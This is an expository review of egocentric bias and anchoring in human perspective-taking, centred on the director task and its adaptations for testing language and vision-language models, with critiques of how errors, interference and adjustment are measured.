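# Egocentric anchoring in perspective-taking by humans and language models

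## What egocentric bias is, and what it would mean for a model to have it

Egocentric bias is the pull of a person's own view or knowledge on their judgments about someone who does not share it. *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000) describes an experiment in which two people sit on opposite sides of an upright grid of slots with objects in them. One person, the director, asks the other to move "the small candle". The listener can see three candles, but a barrier hides the smallest one from the director, so the director must mean the smaller of the two that both can see. Listeners know this, yet they often look at the smallest candle first and sometimes reach for it.

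The smallest candle is privileged information, meaning that only one partner can see it or know about it. The other two candles are in the partners' common ground, which is what both know and know they share. Reaching for the smallest candle is an egocentric error, a response that is right from one's own view but wrong from the other person's. Researchers call this set-up the director task and now also give versions of it to language models.

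Theories of conversation had mostly assumed that listeners look for a speaker's meaning only within common ground. Keysar and colleagues proposed that listeners sometimes consider anything that fits the words from their own perspective, then use common ground to correct mistakes. This strategy can be sensible because it takes little effort, and in ordinary conversation the other person usually notices a misunderstanding and corrects it.

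Adults also show the bias when judging what others think, know or feel. In *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking*, Samuel, Cole and colleagues (2026) list studies in which adults failed to recognise that others did not share their opinions, their expertise or even their thirst. When the difference is in knowledge, psychologists often call the bias the curse of knowledge, and some writers treat "egocentric bias" and "curse of knowledge" as synonyms. The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging or speaking for someone who knows less. For example, a teacher who has known a proof for twenty years might skip the step that the class needs.

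This doesn't mean that adults lack theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, know, believe and want. A listener who is asked which candles the director can see will usually answer correctly. But people can have the ability and still fail to use it at the right moment, and researchers often measure having it and using it separately in models. The explicit-applied gap is a model's accuracy at stating another's view or belief, minus its accuracy at acting on that view or predicting behaviour from it.

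Perspective-taking also has two levels. Level 1 is judging whether someone can see a thing, and Level 2 is judging how it looks from where they are. The candle scene needs only Level 1, since the listener can trace a line from the director's eyes to each slot. Recognizing that a 6 on a table looks like a 9 to the person opposite needs Level 2. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that needs both. When someone sitting opposite asks for "the jar on the left", the listener has to rule out any jar the speaker cannot see, then swap left and right. People make Level-1 judgments quickly. Level-2 judgments take effort because people have to hold back their own view and rotate the scene in their heads, so a wrong answer may come from poor rotation as easily as from a strong pull toward their own view.

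### Errors, interference and anchoring

Discussions of egocentric bias tend to treat three claims as one: that people make egocentric errors, that their own view slows or skews even their correct answers, and that they start from their own view and adjust away from it. Any of these could be true without the others, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

Errors are the easiest sign of egocentric bias to count, but some have other causes. A listener who grabs the smallest candle might be distracted or might prefer small candles. Keysar and colleagues therefore ran a control version in which the blocked slot held a toy monkey. A listener looking for a candle has no reason to touch the monkey, so if listeners reach into that slot more often when it holds a candle, the likely cause is that the candle fits the director's words. The tester must also check that the listener knows what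 the director can see, because a listener who doesn't know this errs from ignorance rather than egocentric bias.

The request must also have only one right answer from the director's side. People can refer to things they cannot see, so what a speaker can see does not settle what the speaker means. The procedure in the candle experiment made it clear that only objects visible to both partners were part of the game, but tests for models do not always specify this. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) showed models a table on which a partition hides the largest block from a director, who then says "move the largest block". Their basic prompt gives the rule for when the director can see a block, but not for which blocks the director's words refer to. A model might therefore pick the hidden block either because it failed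 to use the director's view or because it treated the request as one about the largest block on the table.

Even in a well-controlled task, an error may not involve reasoning about another mind. Samuel, Frohnwieser and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules*, point out that adults make the same mistakes when the experimenter removes the director and tells them not to select items in front of a barrier. In the broad sense, then, egocentric bias is letting something one knows influence a judgment that requires ignoring it. To show that thinking about a person adds to the difficulty, an experimenter needs a version of the task with the same right answers but no person in it.

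Interference is harder to detect, because someone can get every answer right and still be influenced by their own view. One way to detect it is to measure response times. Samson, Apperly and colleagues (2010), in *Seeing it their way*, asked adults to report either their own view or someone else's, on trials where the two views matched and on trials where they differed. According to Ferguson, Apperly and Cane (2016), who describe the experiment, participants were slower and less accurate at judging what an on-screen figure could see when they themselves saw something different. But the figure's view also interfered with participants' reports of their own. A delay alone therefore shows only that the two views compete. To call it egocentric, one would want to find that people's own view interferes more with their judgments about the other person's view than the other person's view interferes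 with judgments about their own.

The other way to detect interference is to let people answer on a continuous scale and check whether their answers are biased in one direction. In the 2020 experiments by Samuel and colleagues, a coloured disc passed under a blue filter, and participants clicked on a colour scale to show how it looked through the filter. An average shift towards the disc's true colour indicates bias, even if no single click is clearly wrong. In one experiment, this shift appeared when participants judged filtered discs that they could not see for themselves. It disappeared when they were told to imagine how the disc looked to another person, which is the opposite of what one would expect if thinking about other people caused the bias.

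The strength of egocentric bias can also change from one moment to the next. Samuel and colleagues (2026) describe a director task in which participants responded faster to a speaker who shared their view than to one whose view was more limited. This advantage disappeared immediately after a trial with the speaker whose view was limited.

The anchoring claim is the strongest because it describes a process. *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) proposes the following steps as a literal description of what people do. A person takes their own view as a first guess about the other person's. If that guess is plainly wrong, they jump some distance away from it and check whether the new guess is plausible for the other person. If it isn't, they jump again. They stop at the first guess that passes, which lies at the edge of the plausible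 range closest to their own view, so they usually correct too little.

Evidence for anchoring and adjustment has to show how the judgment unfolds. If the account is right, people who are hurried should give answers closer to their own view, and people who are not should give answers at the edge of their plausible range nearest that view. Errors and delays alone cannot establish this, because people might instead combine the two views from the outset, giving each some weight, without a starting point or a series of adjustments. Ryskin, Stevenson and Heller take this approach in *Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication*. Even the early glances at the smallest candle are ambiguous. Keysar and colleagues concluded that their data could not distinguish listeners who ignore common ground at first from listeners for whom common ground only partly narrows the search.

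### Measuring what is left of the pull

When answers fall on a scale, a short formula gives the size of the bias:

estimate = own view + *a* × (other's view − own view)

Here *a* is the share of the distance between the two views that the person covers. The residual egocentric bias, 1 − *a*, is the share that remains after correction.

Suppose Anna hears a voicemail in which a friend praises a comedian. She knows the friend hated the show, so she rates the message's sarcasm at 90 out of 100. Listeners who don't know this rate it at 40. When asked to guess their rating, Anna says 60. She has moved 30 of the 50 points between the two ratings, so *a* = 30/50 = 0.6. Her guess is still 20 points too high, so the residual bias is 20/50 = 0.4. If she had guessed 90, *a* would be 0. A guess of 40 would make *a* 1, and a guess of 30 would make it 1.2, which is an overcorrection.

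The same formula can take another form:

estimate = (1 − *a*) × own view + *a* × other's view

This is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.4 on Anna's own view and 0.6 on the other listeners'. She may have started at 90 and adjusted downward, or she may have blended the two views in one step. The number 60 is equally consistent with both processes, so computing *a* measures the size of the bias but doesn't show how it arose.

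The formula also has practical limits. It needs three separate measurements, and experimenters most easily leave out what uninformed people actually think. When the two views nearly coincide, a small error in the estimate produces an absurd value of *a*. Some responses are also all or nothing: a participant reaching for one of two candles can't choose a point 60% of the way between them. One can still calculate a share over many trials, but a residual of 0.4 would then mean that four reaches in ten went to the wrong candle, which could happen without anyone making a partial correction on any single trial.

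### What a model's own view could be

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it receives, called the prompt. A vision-language model also takes images as input. Neither has a physical position in a scene, so anyone testing a model for egocentric bias must first decide what counts as its own perspective. There are several candidates, and they behave differently.

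In an image task, the natural candidate for the model's own perspective is the camera's view. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models a photograph of a card that reads "81", with a toy monkey on the far side, and asked what the monkey sees. The answer key gives "18", the string rotated by 180 degrees. The benchmark counts "81" as egocentric because it repeats the string as it appears in the photograph. That label describes only the answer, which two different failures could produce. The model may not register that the monkey's view differs, or it may register the difference but be unable to rotate the string, and so fall back on the only string it can read. Wang and colleagues therefore test the two abilities separately.

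In a text task, the model's own perspective is everything in the prompt. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) has models speak as characters in a game. In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. The model can translate the Spanish sentence because it is in the prompt. If the character's reply mentions a mirror, the model has given the character information that the character lacks.

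Knowledge from training is a third candidate. A model's training data covers steam engines, so when it plays a medieval monk, the monk may start talking about them even if the prompt never mentions them. Zhang separates this from leaks out of the prompt, which is useful because prompt leaks are easier to test. A tester can swap the mirror for another object and check whether the reply changes with it, but can't so easily swap facts that a model absorbed in training. As Prunty and colleagues note, training data can also inflate a model's test scores, because it contains many stories like those in standard theory-of-mind tests. A correct answer may therefore owe more to familiar patterns than to working out what a character knows.

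A finding of egocentric bias in a model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which perspective biased the model's answers. A model might never let one character's private knowledge affect its answers about other characters, yet still describe every card as it appears from the camera when asked how it looks to someone else.

The evidence for interference and anchoring also changes when the subject is a model. Egocentric errors can be used as evidence in the same way as with people, and they need the same kinds of controls. Reaction times can't, because the time a model takes depends largely on how much text it writes and on the hardware. The closest equivalent of a tilt is a shift in the share of replies when the tester asks the same question repeatedly. Guo and colleagues, for example, gave a model every scene five times under each prompt.

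A reasoning trace, the text that some models write before their answer, need not show the process that produced the answer. A trace that first names the hidden block and then corrects itself therefore does not establish anchoring, even though it resembles a listener glancing at the wrong candle. Guo and colleagues use traces as a clue to how a model interpreted the request, then reword the request to see whether the model's choices shift as that interpretation predicts.

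### Two other biases with similar names

Some research on language models as judges also uses "egocentric bias" to mean a model's tendency to score its own outputs above those of other systems. Here the model favours a text because of where it came from. This can happen even when everyone in the task has the same information, and a model could have this bias and still handle the candle scene correctly.

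The word "anchoring" causes a similar confusion. In the best-known experiments, the anchor is an arbitrary number. People who are first asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles then give larger estimates of its length than people who are first asked about 70 miles, an example that *What have I just done?* takes from Jacowitz and Kahneman. Unlike that number, one's own view of a scene is usually informative, because other people have much the same eyes and ears, so it is a sensible place to start.

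Epley and colleagues argue that the mechanisms differ too. In their view, a number from an experimenter mostly works by bringing to mind facts that agree with it, and paying people for accuracy does little to weaken many of these effects. When people supply the starting point themselves, paying them for accuracy does make them adjust further from it. If a model's guess about a river drifts towards an arbitrary number in the prompt, this shows that the model is sensitive to the number. To learn anything about egocentric bias, a tester would still have to give the model a scene with a second viewpoint.

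## Measuring the bias in people with the director task

The director task began as a communication game. In the 1970s Krauss and Glucksberg seated two people on opposite sides of a blind, gave one of them a chart, and had that person tell the other how to arrange a set of drawings. Adults made almost no mistakes. As Rubio-Fernández (2016) recounts in *The director task*, Keysar and his colleagues adapted the game in the late 1990s to track listeners' eyes. Adults did make mistakes in this version, in which some objects were hidden from the director.

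### The procedure

Keysar and colleagues placed a four-by-four grid of slots on a table between the participant and the director. The participant could see into every slot, but panels on the far side blocked the director's view of two to four of them. The director held a photograph of the grid with the objects in new positions and told the participant how to move the objects to match it. The same slots were blocked in the photograph, so both players knew that the hidden objects were not part of the game.

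The director was really a research assistant with a script. The experimenters let participants think the roles were assigned by chance, and had them swap roles for one practice round so they understood the director's side. They also gave the director mirror-image photographs, which let him make a few believable left-right slips. When the experimenters later offered participants money for correctly guessing whether their partner was a confederate, only 2 of the 20 in the first experiment guessed that he was.

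In each round the director gave a critical instruction, such as "the small candle," that picked out one object from his side and a different one from the participant's. Another grid had three blocks, and panels hid the lowest one from the director. When he asked for "the bottom block," the right answer was the lower of the two blocks he could see.

Each participant completed 12 grids, six in the test version and six in the control version, where an object such as the toy monkey replaced the tempting object. The experimenters varied which grids appeared in which version across participants, so that each grid was used in both.

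The experimenters scored looks, reaches and moves. A camera on a headband tracked the participant's left eye, and a look counted if the gaze stayed in a slot for at least a tenth of a second. Counting started when the director said the critical words, such as "small candle", and stopped at the last look at the right object before the participant reached for it. A reach was a hand going towards the hidden object, and a move was picking it up and putting it somewhere else. People look at things for many reasons, so looks are weak evidence of the bias unless participants make fewer of them in the control version. A reach is much stronger evidence, and a move means that the participant never caught the mistake.

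### What adults look at and reach for

In the first experiment, participants looked into the critical hidden slot 1.01 times per trial when its contents fitted the instruction, and 0.65 times when they didn't. They also looked for longer, a total of 420 milliseconds compared with 178. On average, they first looked at the hidden object more than half a second before they first looked at the right one. They settled on the right object about 1.4 seconds later than in the control trials, but a few very slow trials inflate that average, and the medians differ by 0.7 seconds.

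Participants reached for the hidden object in 23% of the test trials and in none of the control trials. They corrected the reach in 6% of the test trials and moved the object in the other 17%.

Keysar and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 40 new participants, to test whether people had simply lost track of which slots the director could see into. This time the same slots were blocked in every grid, and the participants put the objects into them themselves. These changes made little difference. Participants still reached for the hidden object in 20% of test trials and moved it in 15%, compared with a single reach in all the control trials. The median delay was again 0.7 seconds.

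These participants weren't ignoring the director, either. In the five seconds before the critical instruction, they looked at the shared objects more than at the hidden ones, as if getting ready to choose among them. But once the director spoke, their eyes still went to the hidden object.

Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) argue in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* that by the age of six, children can tell their own mental states from other people's, yet even adults do not reliably use this ability to interpret what others do. This conclusion depends heavily on what "reliably" means, because adults in the two experiments above avoided moving the wrong object in more than four out of five test trials.

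### Replacing the director with a rule

Adults also make errors when a rule takes the director's place, so the question is whether they make more of them with a director.

*Why are there limits on theory of mind use?* (Apperly, Carroll and colleagues, 2010) found that adults made more errors when they had to interpret instructions from the speaker's perspective than when they had to follow an arbitrary rule. In two other experiments, making participants switch between perspectives did not change how often they failed. The paper concludes that adults are good at switching perspectives but relatively bad at using what someone else knows to work out what that person means.

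Dumontheil, Apperly and Blakemore (2010) used the same comparison to study development, in *Online usage of theory of mind continues to develop in late adolescence*. Their director was a figure on a laptop screen, standing behind shelves that held eight objects. He could not see into five of the 16 slots. A recorded voice gave the instructions, and participants dragged objects with a mouse. For instance, when the voice asked for "the small ball", the right choice was a tennis ball, because the smaller golf ball that participants could see was hidden from the director.

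Before starting, every participant had to name one object that the director could see and one that he could not, and all of them did so correctly. They then got no further feedback about taking his view into account.

In the second half, the experimenters told participants that the director had gone, that the instructions would now refer only to objects in the clear slots, and that they should ignore anything against a grey background. The grey slots were the ones the director could not have seen into, so the display stayed the same and participants still had to rule out the same objects.

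Each half had 64 instructions, and only eight of them were critical. The other 56 had the same answer from either side of the shelves, so someone who forgot about the director would still get those right and might never notice that anything was wrong.

Participants made many more errors on the critical instructions with the director than with the rule. The effect was very large, with a partial eta squared (the share of the effect-plus-error variance that the effect accounts for) of 0.77. Every age group also did somewhat worse on the rule's critical trials than on its control trials. So part of the difficulty comes from holding back the best match, and a larger part appears only when participants have to work out the answer from the director's view.

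Two details make the size of that difference less certain. Everyone did the director half first, so that they couldn't carry the rule into it. They therefore had more practice by the time they followed the rule. They also took longer over their correct answers in the rule half, and slowing down may have made them somewhat more accurate.

Later findings are mostly similar. *Development of online use of theory of mind during adolescence* (Symeonidou, Dumontheil and colleagues, 2016) tracked the eyes of 65 children, adolescents and adults on a computer version of the task. Rubio-Fernández lists it among the studies that found more interference with a director than with a rule. *Error rate on the director's task* (Legg, Olivier and colleagues, 2017) reports that errors depend on whether participants need to take another's perspective, but not on the type of perspective. But Samuel and colleagues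 cite a director-task experiment in which people were faster when taking the director's perspective than when following a rule, and just as accurate.

### Children, adolescents and adults

In *Perspective taking in children and adults* (2004), Epley, Morewedge and Keysar found that children and adults were similar in their first looks at the hidden object, but adults corrected themselves more often before acting. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use these results as a human baseline for models in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*. They give the rates of egocentric reaches as 52% for 33 children with a mean age of 6.2 and 24% for adults.

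The paper's subtitle, "equivalent egocentrism but differential correction", summarizes its interpretation that adults are pulled toward their own view as strongly as children are, but are better at overruling it. Children and adults clearly differ in their reaches. The claim that the pull is equal is less certain, because it rests on finding no difference in early looks, and a study with 33 children could easily miss a small one.

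Dumontheil and colleagues followed the change past childhood by testing 177 girls and women aged 7 to 27. From age 7 to 17, accuracy improved by about the same amount with the director as with the rule. One would expect this if children were getting better at things both halves require, such as remembering an instruction and holding back a tempting response.

The pattern changed between the oldest adolescents (14 to 17) and the adults (19 to 27). The two groups did equally well with the rule, but the adolescents made more errors with the director. The paper takes this as a sign that people are still getting better at using theory of mind in their late teens, long after they pass the standard tests for having it. The evidence for this late improvement is fairly thin. The direct comparison between the two groups just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052), although the test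 of whether the age difference was larger with the director did pass it (p = 0.03). The groups also differed in more than age, since the adults came from a university's volunteer list and the adolescents from two London girls' schools, though their verbal ability was similar.

The error rates are high. Zhang and colleagues use the published results to calculate an explicit-applied gap for three of the age groups: 0.72 for ages 7 to 9, 0.59 for ages 14 to 17, and 0.44 for adults. Since all the participants had correctly named an object that the director couldn't see, each gap is roughly equal to the group's error rate.

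Individuals also varied widely around these averages. Dumontheil and colleagues had to exclude 35 of the 177 participants from the response-time analysis because they had no correct answers in one of the conditions. Accuracy on the critical trials ranged across the scale, so the sample did not split neatly into people who understood the task and people who didn't. Many participants used the director's view on some trials but not on others.

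### Working memory and distraction

If people have to work to overrule their own view, they should do worse when they have less mental capacity to spare. *Reflexively mindblind* (Lin, Keysar and Epley, 2010) reports two experiments that tested this. In one, people with lower working memory capacity, who can hold less in mind while using it, were worse at taking a speaker's intention into account when following instructions. In the other, a second task that demanded attention also made participants worse at this.

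The distraction experiment is the stronger evidence because the experimenters imposed the distraction themselves. People with low working memory differ from others in many ways, any of which might explain their errors. The researchers conclude that people use their own knowledge reflexively but must make an effort to use their theory of mind.

Rubio-Fernández accepts that performance on the director task depends on attention but rejects the general conclusion. Lin, Keysar and Epley used no other communication task, so their results could equally mean that the director task is unusually demanding. Researchers could test this by adding the same distraction to the rule version. If it impaired performance as much there, the effort would seem to come from ignoring objects rather than from thinking about the speaker.

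### Why there is no single human error rate

The published error rates for adults run from zero to over 40%, depending on the version of the task.

| Version | Source | Participants | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real grid, live director | Keysar and colleagues | 20 adults | Reached for hidden object | 23% |
| Same session | Keysar and colleagues | 20 adults | Moved hidden object | 17% |
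| Real grid, participants hid the objects | Keysar and colleagues | 40 adults | Reached for hidden object | 20% |
| Reaching version | Epley, Morewedge and Keysar | Adults | Reached for hidden object | 24% |
| Reaching version | Epley, Morewedge and Keysar | 33 children, mean age 6.2 | Reached for hidden object | 52% |
| Figure on a screen | Dumontheil and colleagues | Adults, 19 to 27 | Failed to move the right object | about 44% |
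| Figure on a screen | Dumontheil and colleagues | Children, 7 to 9 | Failed to move the right object | about 72% |
| Two computers, live partner, four objects | Rubio-Fernández | 21 adults | Clicked on wrong object | 0% |

Adults tested with a figure on a screen did almost as badly as six-year-olds in the reaching version, and children of 7 to 9 did worse on screen than those six-year-olds. This reflects the greater difficulty of the screen version, not an increase in egocentrism after age six, and such a difference in difficulty can matter as much as a decade of development. A model that fails half the time would look like a young child by the norms of the reaching version and close to an adult by those of the screen version.

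Some of the variation comes from scoring alone. The same 20 adults have an error rate of 23% if corrected reaches count as errors and 17% if they don't.

Time probably matters too. In the first experiment by Keysar and colleagues, adults took a median of 2.8 seconds after the critical words to settle on the right object. On the screen version, participants had 3.6 seconds after each instruction ended to choose an object and drag it. Anyone who needed longer than usual to correct a first impression could run out of time.

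The displays also differ in how tempting the wrong answer is. In the candle scene, the hidden candle fits "the small candle" better than the target does. In Rubio-Fernández's four-object version, the hidden object either was identical to the target or differed from it in colour, which the director usually mentioned, so it fitted the words no better than the target did. Participants also had only one slot to watch.

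Experiments also differ in whether the director talks like a real person. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* compares two replications, one with a scripted speaker and one without. According to the paper, the critical instructions in the original experiments are uncooperative because they give too little information, and the listeners' apparent failures are really successes. A director who knows that there are objects behind the panels and wants to be understood might ask for "the small white candle on the left", in case there's another candle she can't see. A listener who expects this kind of care could reasonably take a bare "small candle" to mean the smallest one. If this is right, some of the errors come from trusting the speaker too much, and listeners should make fewer of them with a partner who is free to choose her own words.

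Keysar's Multilingualism and Decision-Making Lab has found that Chinese participants are more sensitive than American ones to a speaker's perspective when an instruction is ambiguous. Wu and colleagues (2013), from the same lab, attribute this to differences in correction, much as Epley, Morewedge and Keysar explain age differences. The lab has also published evidence that mood affects how people use theory of mind.

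None of these experiments varies all the factors at once, so we can't say how much each contributes. A comparison between a model and people is fair only if both did the same version of the task, with the same instructions and scoring.

### Does the task measure theory of mind?

Rubio-Fernández makes two objections to using the task as a test of theory of mind. First, people can do well on it through selective attention. Once they notice which slots are blocked, they can ignore those slots and needn't think about the director at all. Second, the task requires people to set aside the fact that speakers can refer to things they can't currently see. A participant who considers the hidden candle might be reasoning sensibly about what the director knows, without limiting that to what he can see.

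To test these ideas, she had 21 pairs of students play a version on two computers. The follower saw four objects, one of them in a grey cell, and believed that this cell was always empty on the director's screen. Halfway through, without telling anyone, she moved the director's grey cell so that the director could see the object that was supposed to be hidden. When both players saw an orange fish and a blue fish, the director asked for "the orange fish". But to a follower who thought that the director could see only one fish, the colour was unnecessary, because "the fish" would have been enough.

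Sixteen of the 21 followers came to suspect that the director could sometimes see into the grey cell, and all of them could give examples. They looked at the grey cell less and less during the first half of the game, then more again in the second half. The usual scoring would count these extra looks as egocentric interference, but they came from people who were actively wondering what their partner knew.

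Four followers noticed nothing odd in the instructions and reported that they had tried to ignore the grey cell. They would score as excellent perspective-takers on the usual measures, although they paid the least attention to what the director knew.

This is good evidence that looks at a hidden object are ambiguous. The evidence on selective attention is weaker, because it depends on what four people said about their own strategy, and they made too few eye movements to analyse reliably. The questionnaire also asked followers directly whether they had suspected the director could see into the cell, which may have prompted some of the suspicions they reported. And because nobody clicked on the wrong object, the experiment can't explain why people do in other versions of the task.

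The rule control is the best available reply to the objection that the task is difficult only because it requires selective attention. Participants following the rule see the same kind of shelves and have to ignore the same slots, so if the objection were right, they should make about as many errors as with the director. They make far fewer, so something about working out the answer from the director's view adds to the difficulty.

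The extra difficulty in the director half may not come from thinking about a mind. In the rule half, Dumontheil and colleagues told participants which objects the instructions referred to. In the director half, they told participants that the director had a different view, and participants had to work out that his words applied only to what he could see. Rubio-Fernández calls this assumption artificial, so the rule control can't answer her point about unseen objects. A better comparison would state the same restriction in both halves, telling participants that "the director is only talking about things he can see" in one and that "the instructions are only about objects in clear slots" in the other. If the director half were still harder, a misunderstanding about what the director could mean would be a much less likely explanation.

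Santiesteban and colleagues (2015) explain the gap differently. They replaced the director with a picture of a camera and found that this made little difference to performance in either autistic or non-autistic adults. In their view, participants use spatial geometry to work out where objects lie relative to the figure or the camera, and the rule is easier because it requires none. Rubio-Fernández replies that the comparison is unfair, like testing a tennis player against a wall. She argues that a drawing of a person has no more of a mind than a drawing of a camera does, so participants could represent the director's thoughts only by pretending.

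People may also be able to do well by following a rule of their own. Zhang and colleagues calculated that autistic adults in a study by Begeer and colleagues (2010) had a smaller explicit-applied gap than the comparison group, 0.34 against 0.43. Zhang and colleagues note that this fits the rule-based strategy Begeer and colleagues describe. If the autistic participants treated the blocked slots as off limits, they were more accurate than the comparison group without having to consider what the director knew.

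## Testing whether people start from their own view and adjust

A listener who reaches for the hidden candle may have started from her own view and not corrected it in time. She may instead have given both views some weight from the outset, or trusted the director to mention anything that mattered. The reach looks the same in all three cases, so error rates on the director task can't show which process produced it. In 2004, Epley and colleagues tried to test the process itself with five experiments, each on a different prediction of serial adjustment, the step-by-step correction away from one's own view.

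### Five experiments on serial adjustment

If people adjust but stop early, their estimates of what others think should be a weaker version of their own view. The first experiment tested this with 70 students at the University of Chicago and twelve stories about a man called Tom. In one story, Tom goes to see a comedian and either loves or hates the show. Participants then heard the message he left for his friend Steve, who doesn't know how the evening went. In it, Tom says Steve has to see for himself how hilarious the comedian is. (The earlier example of Anna's voicemail is a simplified version of this story.) Thirty participants judged whether Tom meant the message sarcastically, and the other 40 judged whether Steve would hear it that way.

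Scores ran from −1 for sincere to 1 for sarcastic. Participants who judged Tom's meaning averaged 0.61 after a bad event and −0.52 after a good one, a difference of 1.13. Those who judged Steve's interpretation averaged 0.34 and −0.27, a difference of 0.61. Steve hears the same recording either way, so the correct difference for him is zero. Participants therefore allowed for his ignorance, but not fully, and the residual bias was 0.61/1.13, or 0.54. Stories in which the event changed judgments of Tom's meaning more also tended to be those in which it changed judgments of Steve's interpretation more (r = 0.70 across the twelve stories).

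These results fit serial adjustment, but they fit a weighted average equally well, with 54% of the weight on one's own view. The second experiment was a stricter test. If people adjust step by step, each step takes time, so those who have to hurry should end up closer to their own view. Epley and colleagues played the same messages to 96 other students and asked them, yes or no, whether the listener would hear sarcasm. They gave half the students three seconds after a beep to answer and told the rest to take their time.

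Hurried participants expected listeners to hear sarcasm in 66% of the messages that followed a bad event and 28% of those that followed a good one. Unhurried participants expected it in 50% and 45%. If hurrying had only made people careless, their answers would have drifted toward 50% in both kinds of story. They moved away from 50%, toward what the participants themselves knew, so this is probably the best evidence in the paper.

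The same experiment tested whether people take longer to conclude that someone else sees things differently. Hurried participants took 1,013 milliseconds to answer that the listener would disagree with their reading, and 820 milliseconds to answer that the listener would share it. This fits the idea that "different" answers need more steps, but there is another explanation for such delays, discussed below.

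The unhurried participants showed no significant bias, which fits poorly with the theory that people usually stop adjusting too early. Epley and colleagues suspect that the instruction to take their time kept these participants adjusting for longer. They may be right, but the students in the first experiment also had no deadline and were clearly biased, so the explicit instruction would have to account for the difference.

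Paying people for accuracy should also prolong adjustment, since each step takes effort. In the third experiment, researchers gave 61 students outside a dining hall at the University of British Columbia a cup of Coke and a cup of Pepsi, telling them which was which. The students estimated what percentage of tasters without this information could tell the two apart. In a pretest with 32 such tasters, half identified the drinks correctly. Students with no incentive guessed 64.8%. Students who could win a $50 gift certificate for the most accurate estimate guessed 54.4%, which did not differ significantly from the pretest result.

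The incentive clearly helped, but it may not have done so by making students adjust further from their own view. Fifty per cent is also the score tasters would get by guessing. A student who thinks harder for $50 might realize this and go straight to an estimate near 50, without starting from how different the colas taste to her and gradually adjusting.

In the fourth experiment, Epley and colleagues tried to change how readily people accept the values they consider early on. They relied on earlier findings that people are more likely to accept a thought while nodding and to reject it while shaking their heads. Epley and Gilovich had already tested the effect of these head movements on date estimates. Most people estimate the year of George Washington's first election by starting at 1776 and moving later. Those who nodded gave earlier years than those who shook their heads, as if they had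 stopped adjusting sooner.

Fifty-three students at Cornell listened to part of a Queen song played backwards. The experimenter told about half of them to listen for the words "It's fun to smoke marijuana", and 88% of this group heard them, while nobody in the other group did. All the students then learned that some people hear the phrase. While either nodding or shaking their heads, they estimated how many of their peers would hear it without a hint.

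| | Nodding | Shaking |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the phrase beforehand | 55% | 44% |
| Did not know it | 16% | 28% |

The design is clever because nodding, if it makes people stop adjusting early, should move the two groups' estimates in opposite directions. It should raise the estimates of students who heard the phrase, who start high and adjust down, and lower those of students who heard nothing, who start low and adjust up. If nodding only made people say larger numbers, estimates would rise in both rows. The evidence is weak, though. With about 13 people in each cell, the crossover just passed the usual threshold for significance, and neither row's difference was significant by itself.

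### Where the adjustment stops

None of the four experiments tests why people stop adjusting too early. To test whether they settle for the first plausible answer, Epley and colleagues had 78 Harvard students read Tom's messages as emails. Some students estimated how many of 100 readers would take an email as sincere, and others gave the lowest and highest percentages they considered plausible. Half of each group had only three seconds to respond.

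| Story and time | Average estimate | Average plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Bad event, no deadline | 61% | 59–73% |
| Good event, no deadline | 78% | 64–78% |
| Bad event, three seconds | 44% | 59–73% |
| Good event, three seconds | 83% | 65–78% |

Without a deadline, the estimates fall almost exactly at the end of the range nearest the participants' own reading. This is Epley and colleagues' main argument against weighting. They argue that if people mixed two pieces of information, the same mixture would determine both their upper and lower limits, and their estimates should fall near the middle of the range, which is about 66% after a bad event and 71% after a good one.

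The hurried estimates are a problem for this argument. People who stop at the first plausible value shouldn't stop at 44% when the lowest plausible value is 59%. Epley and colleagues reply that hurried people lower their standard for what they accept, and that people who give a range don't arrive at it by adjusting. But if the two groups were doing different things, it's less clear why the end of one group's range should mark where the other group stops. The researchers had good reason to use separate groups, since giving a range could influence an estimate and vice versa, but this meant they couldn't compare anyone's estimate with that person's own range. Asking the same people for both, a few weeks apart, would be a fairer test of the stopping rule.

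There is also modest direct evidence that people consider other values before settling on an answer. In a 2000 study that Epley and colleagues describe, Gilovich and others had people put on an embarrassing T-shirt and estimate how many others in the room could name the person pictured on it. Of the wearers, 73% said they had considered another number first, and for 72% of those, that number was higher than their final answer. So about half of all wearers reported the downward movement that serial adjustment predicts.

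### Response times and later tests

If people start from their own view and adjust in steps, larger adjustments should take longer. Tamir and Mitchell (2013) tested this in three studies in *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences*. Participants judged another person's attitudes and reported their own, and the researchers measured how far apart the two answers were on each item. Response times rose steadily with that distance, but only when the other person was similar to the participant.

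The restriction to similar people fits the theory reasonably well. Epley and colleagues had said that people would not start from their own view when it seems irrelevant, as when a logger tries to guess what an environmentalist thinks. People on opposite sides of a dispute tend to overestimate how much they disagree, whereas starting from their own view and adjusting too little would make them underestimate it. The restriction also makes the theory harder to refute, because one can explain a missing effect by saying that the participants didn't start from their own view.

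Later studies have mostly confirmed the link between distance and time, but have had mixed results on whether it holds only for similar people. *Testing the similarity-projection hypothesis using the reaction time paradigm* varied the tasks and the people being judged. Two of its studies found the link only for similar people, and a third found it for dissimilar people too. The paper suggests that people may rely on themselves whenever they know little about the other person. Wang, Simpson and Todd (2023), in *Egocentric anchoring-and-adjustment underlies social inferences about known others*, extended the question from strangers to people the participants knew, using eight experiments and four sets of materials.

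People may also start from someone else's view. In *Anchoring on Self and Others During Social Inferences* (2017), participants judged someone who resembled a person important to them, such as a partner or close friend. They took longer the more their answers for these two people differed, but less time the more their answers for the person being judged differed from their own. If people adjust from a friend's view, the resulting bias would be toward that view and so would not be egocentric.

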